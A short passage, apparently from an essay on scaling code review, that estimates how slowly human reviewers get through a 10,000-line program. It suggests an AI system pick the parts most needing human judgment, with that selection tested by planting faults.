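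Reviews at the company suggest a much slower pace. A program of 10,000 lines is the size of about 164 of its median pull requests in 2026. At three commented reviews a month, the median reviewer would need four and a half years to review it. This reflects how much time people set aside for reviewing more than how fast they can read. Fifty such reviewers could finish in about a month, but each would have read only about 200 lines, and they could all miss a fault that depends on two distant parts of the program.

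An AI system could shorten the job by picking the leaves that most need a person's judgment. If it chose 100 of the 1,000, the reviewer could judge them in less than two hours. Whether the review caught a fault would then depend mostly on the AI's selection, which developers could test by planting faults in the tree beforehand.
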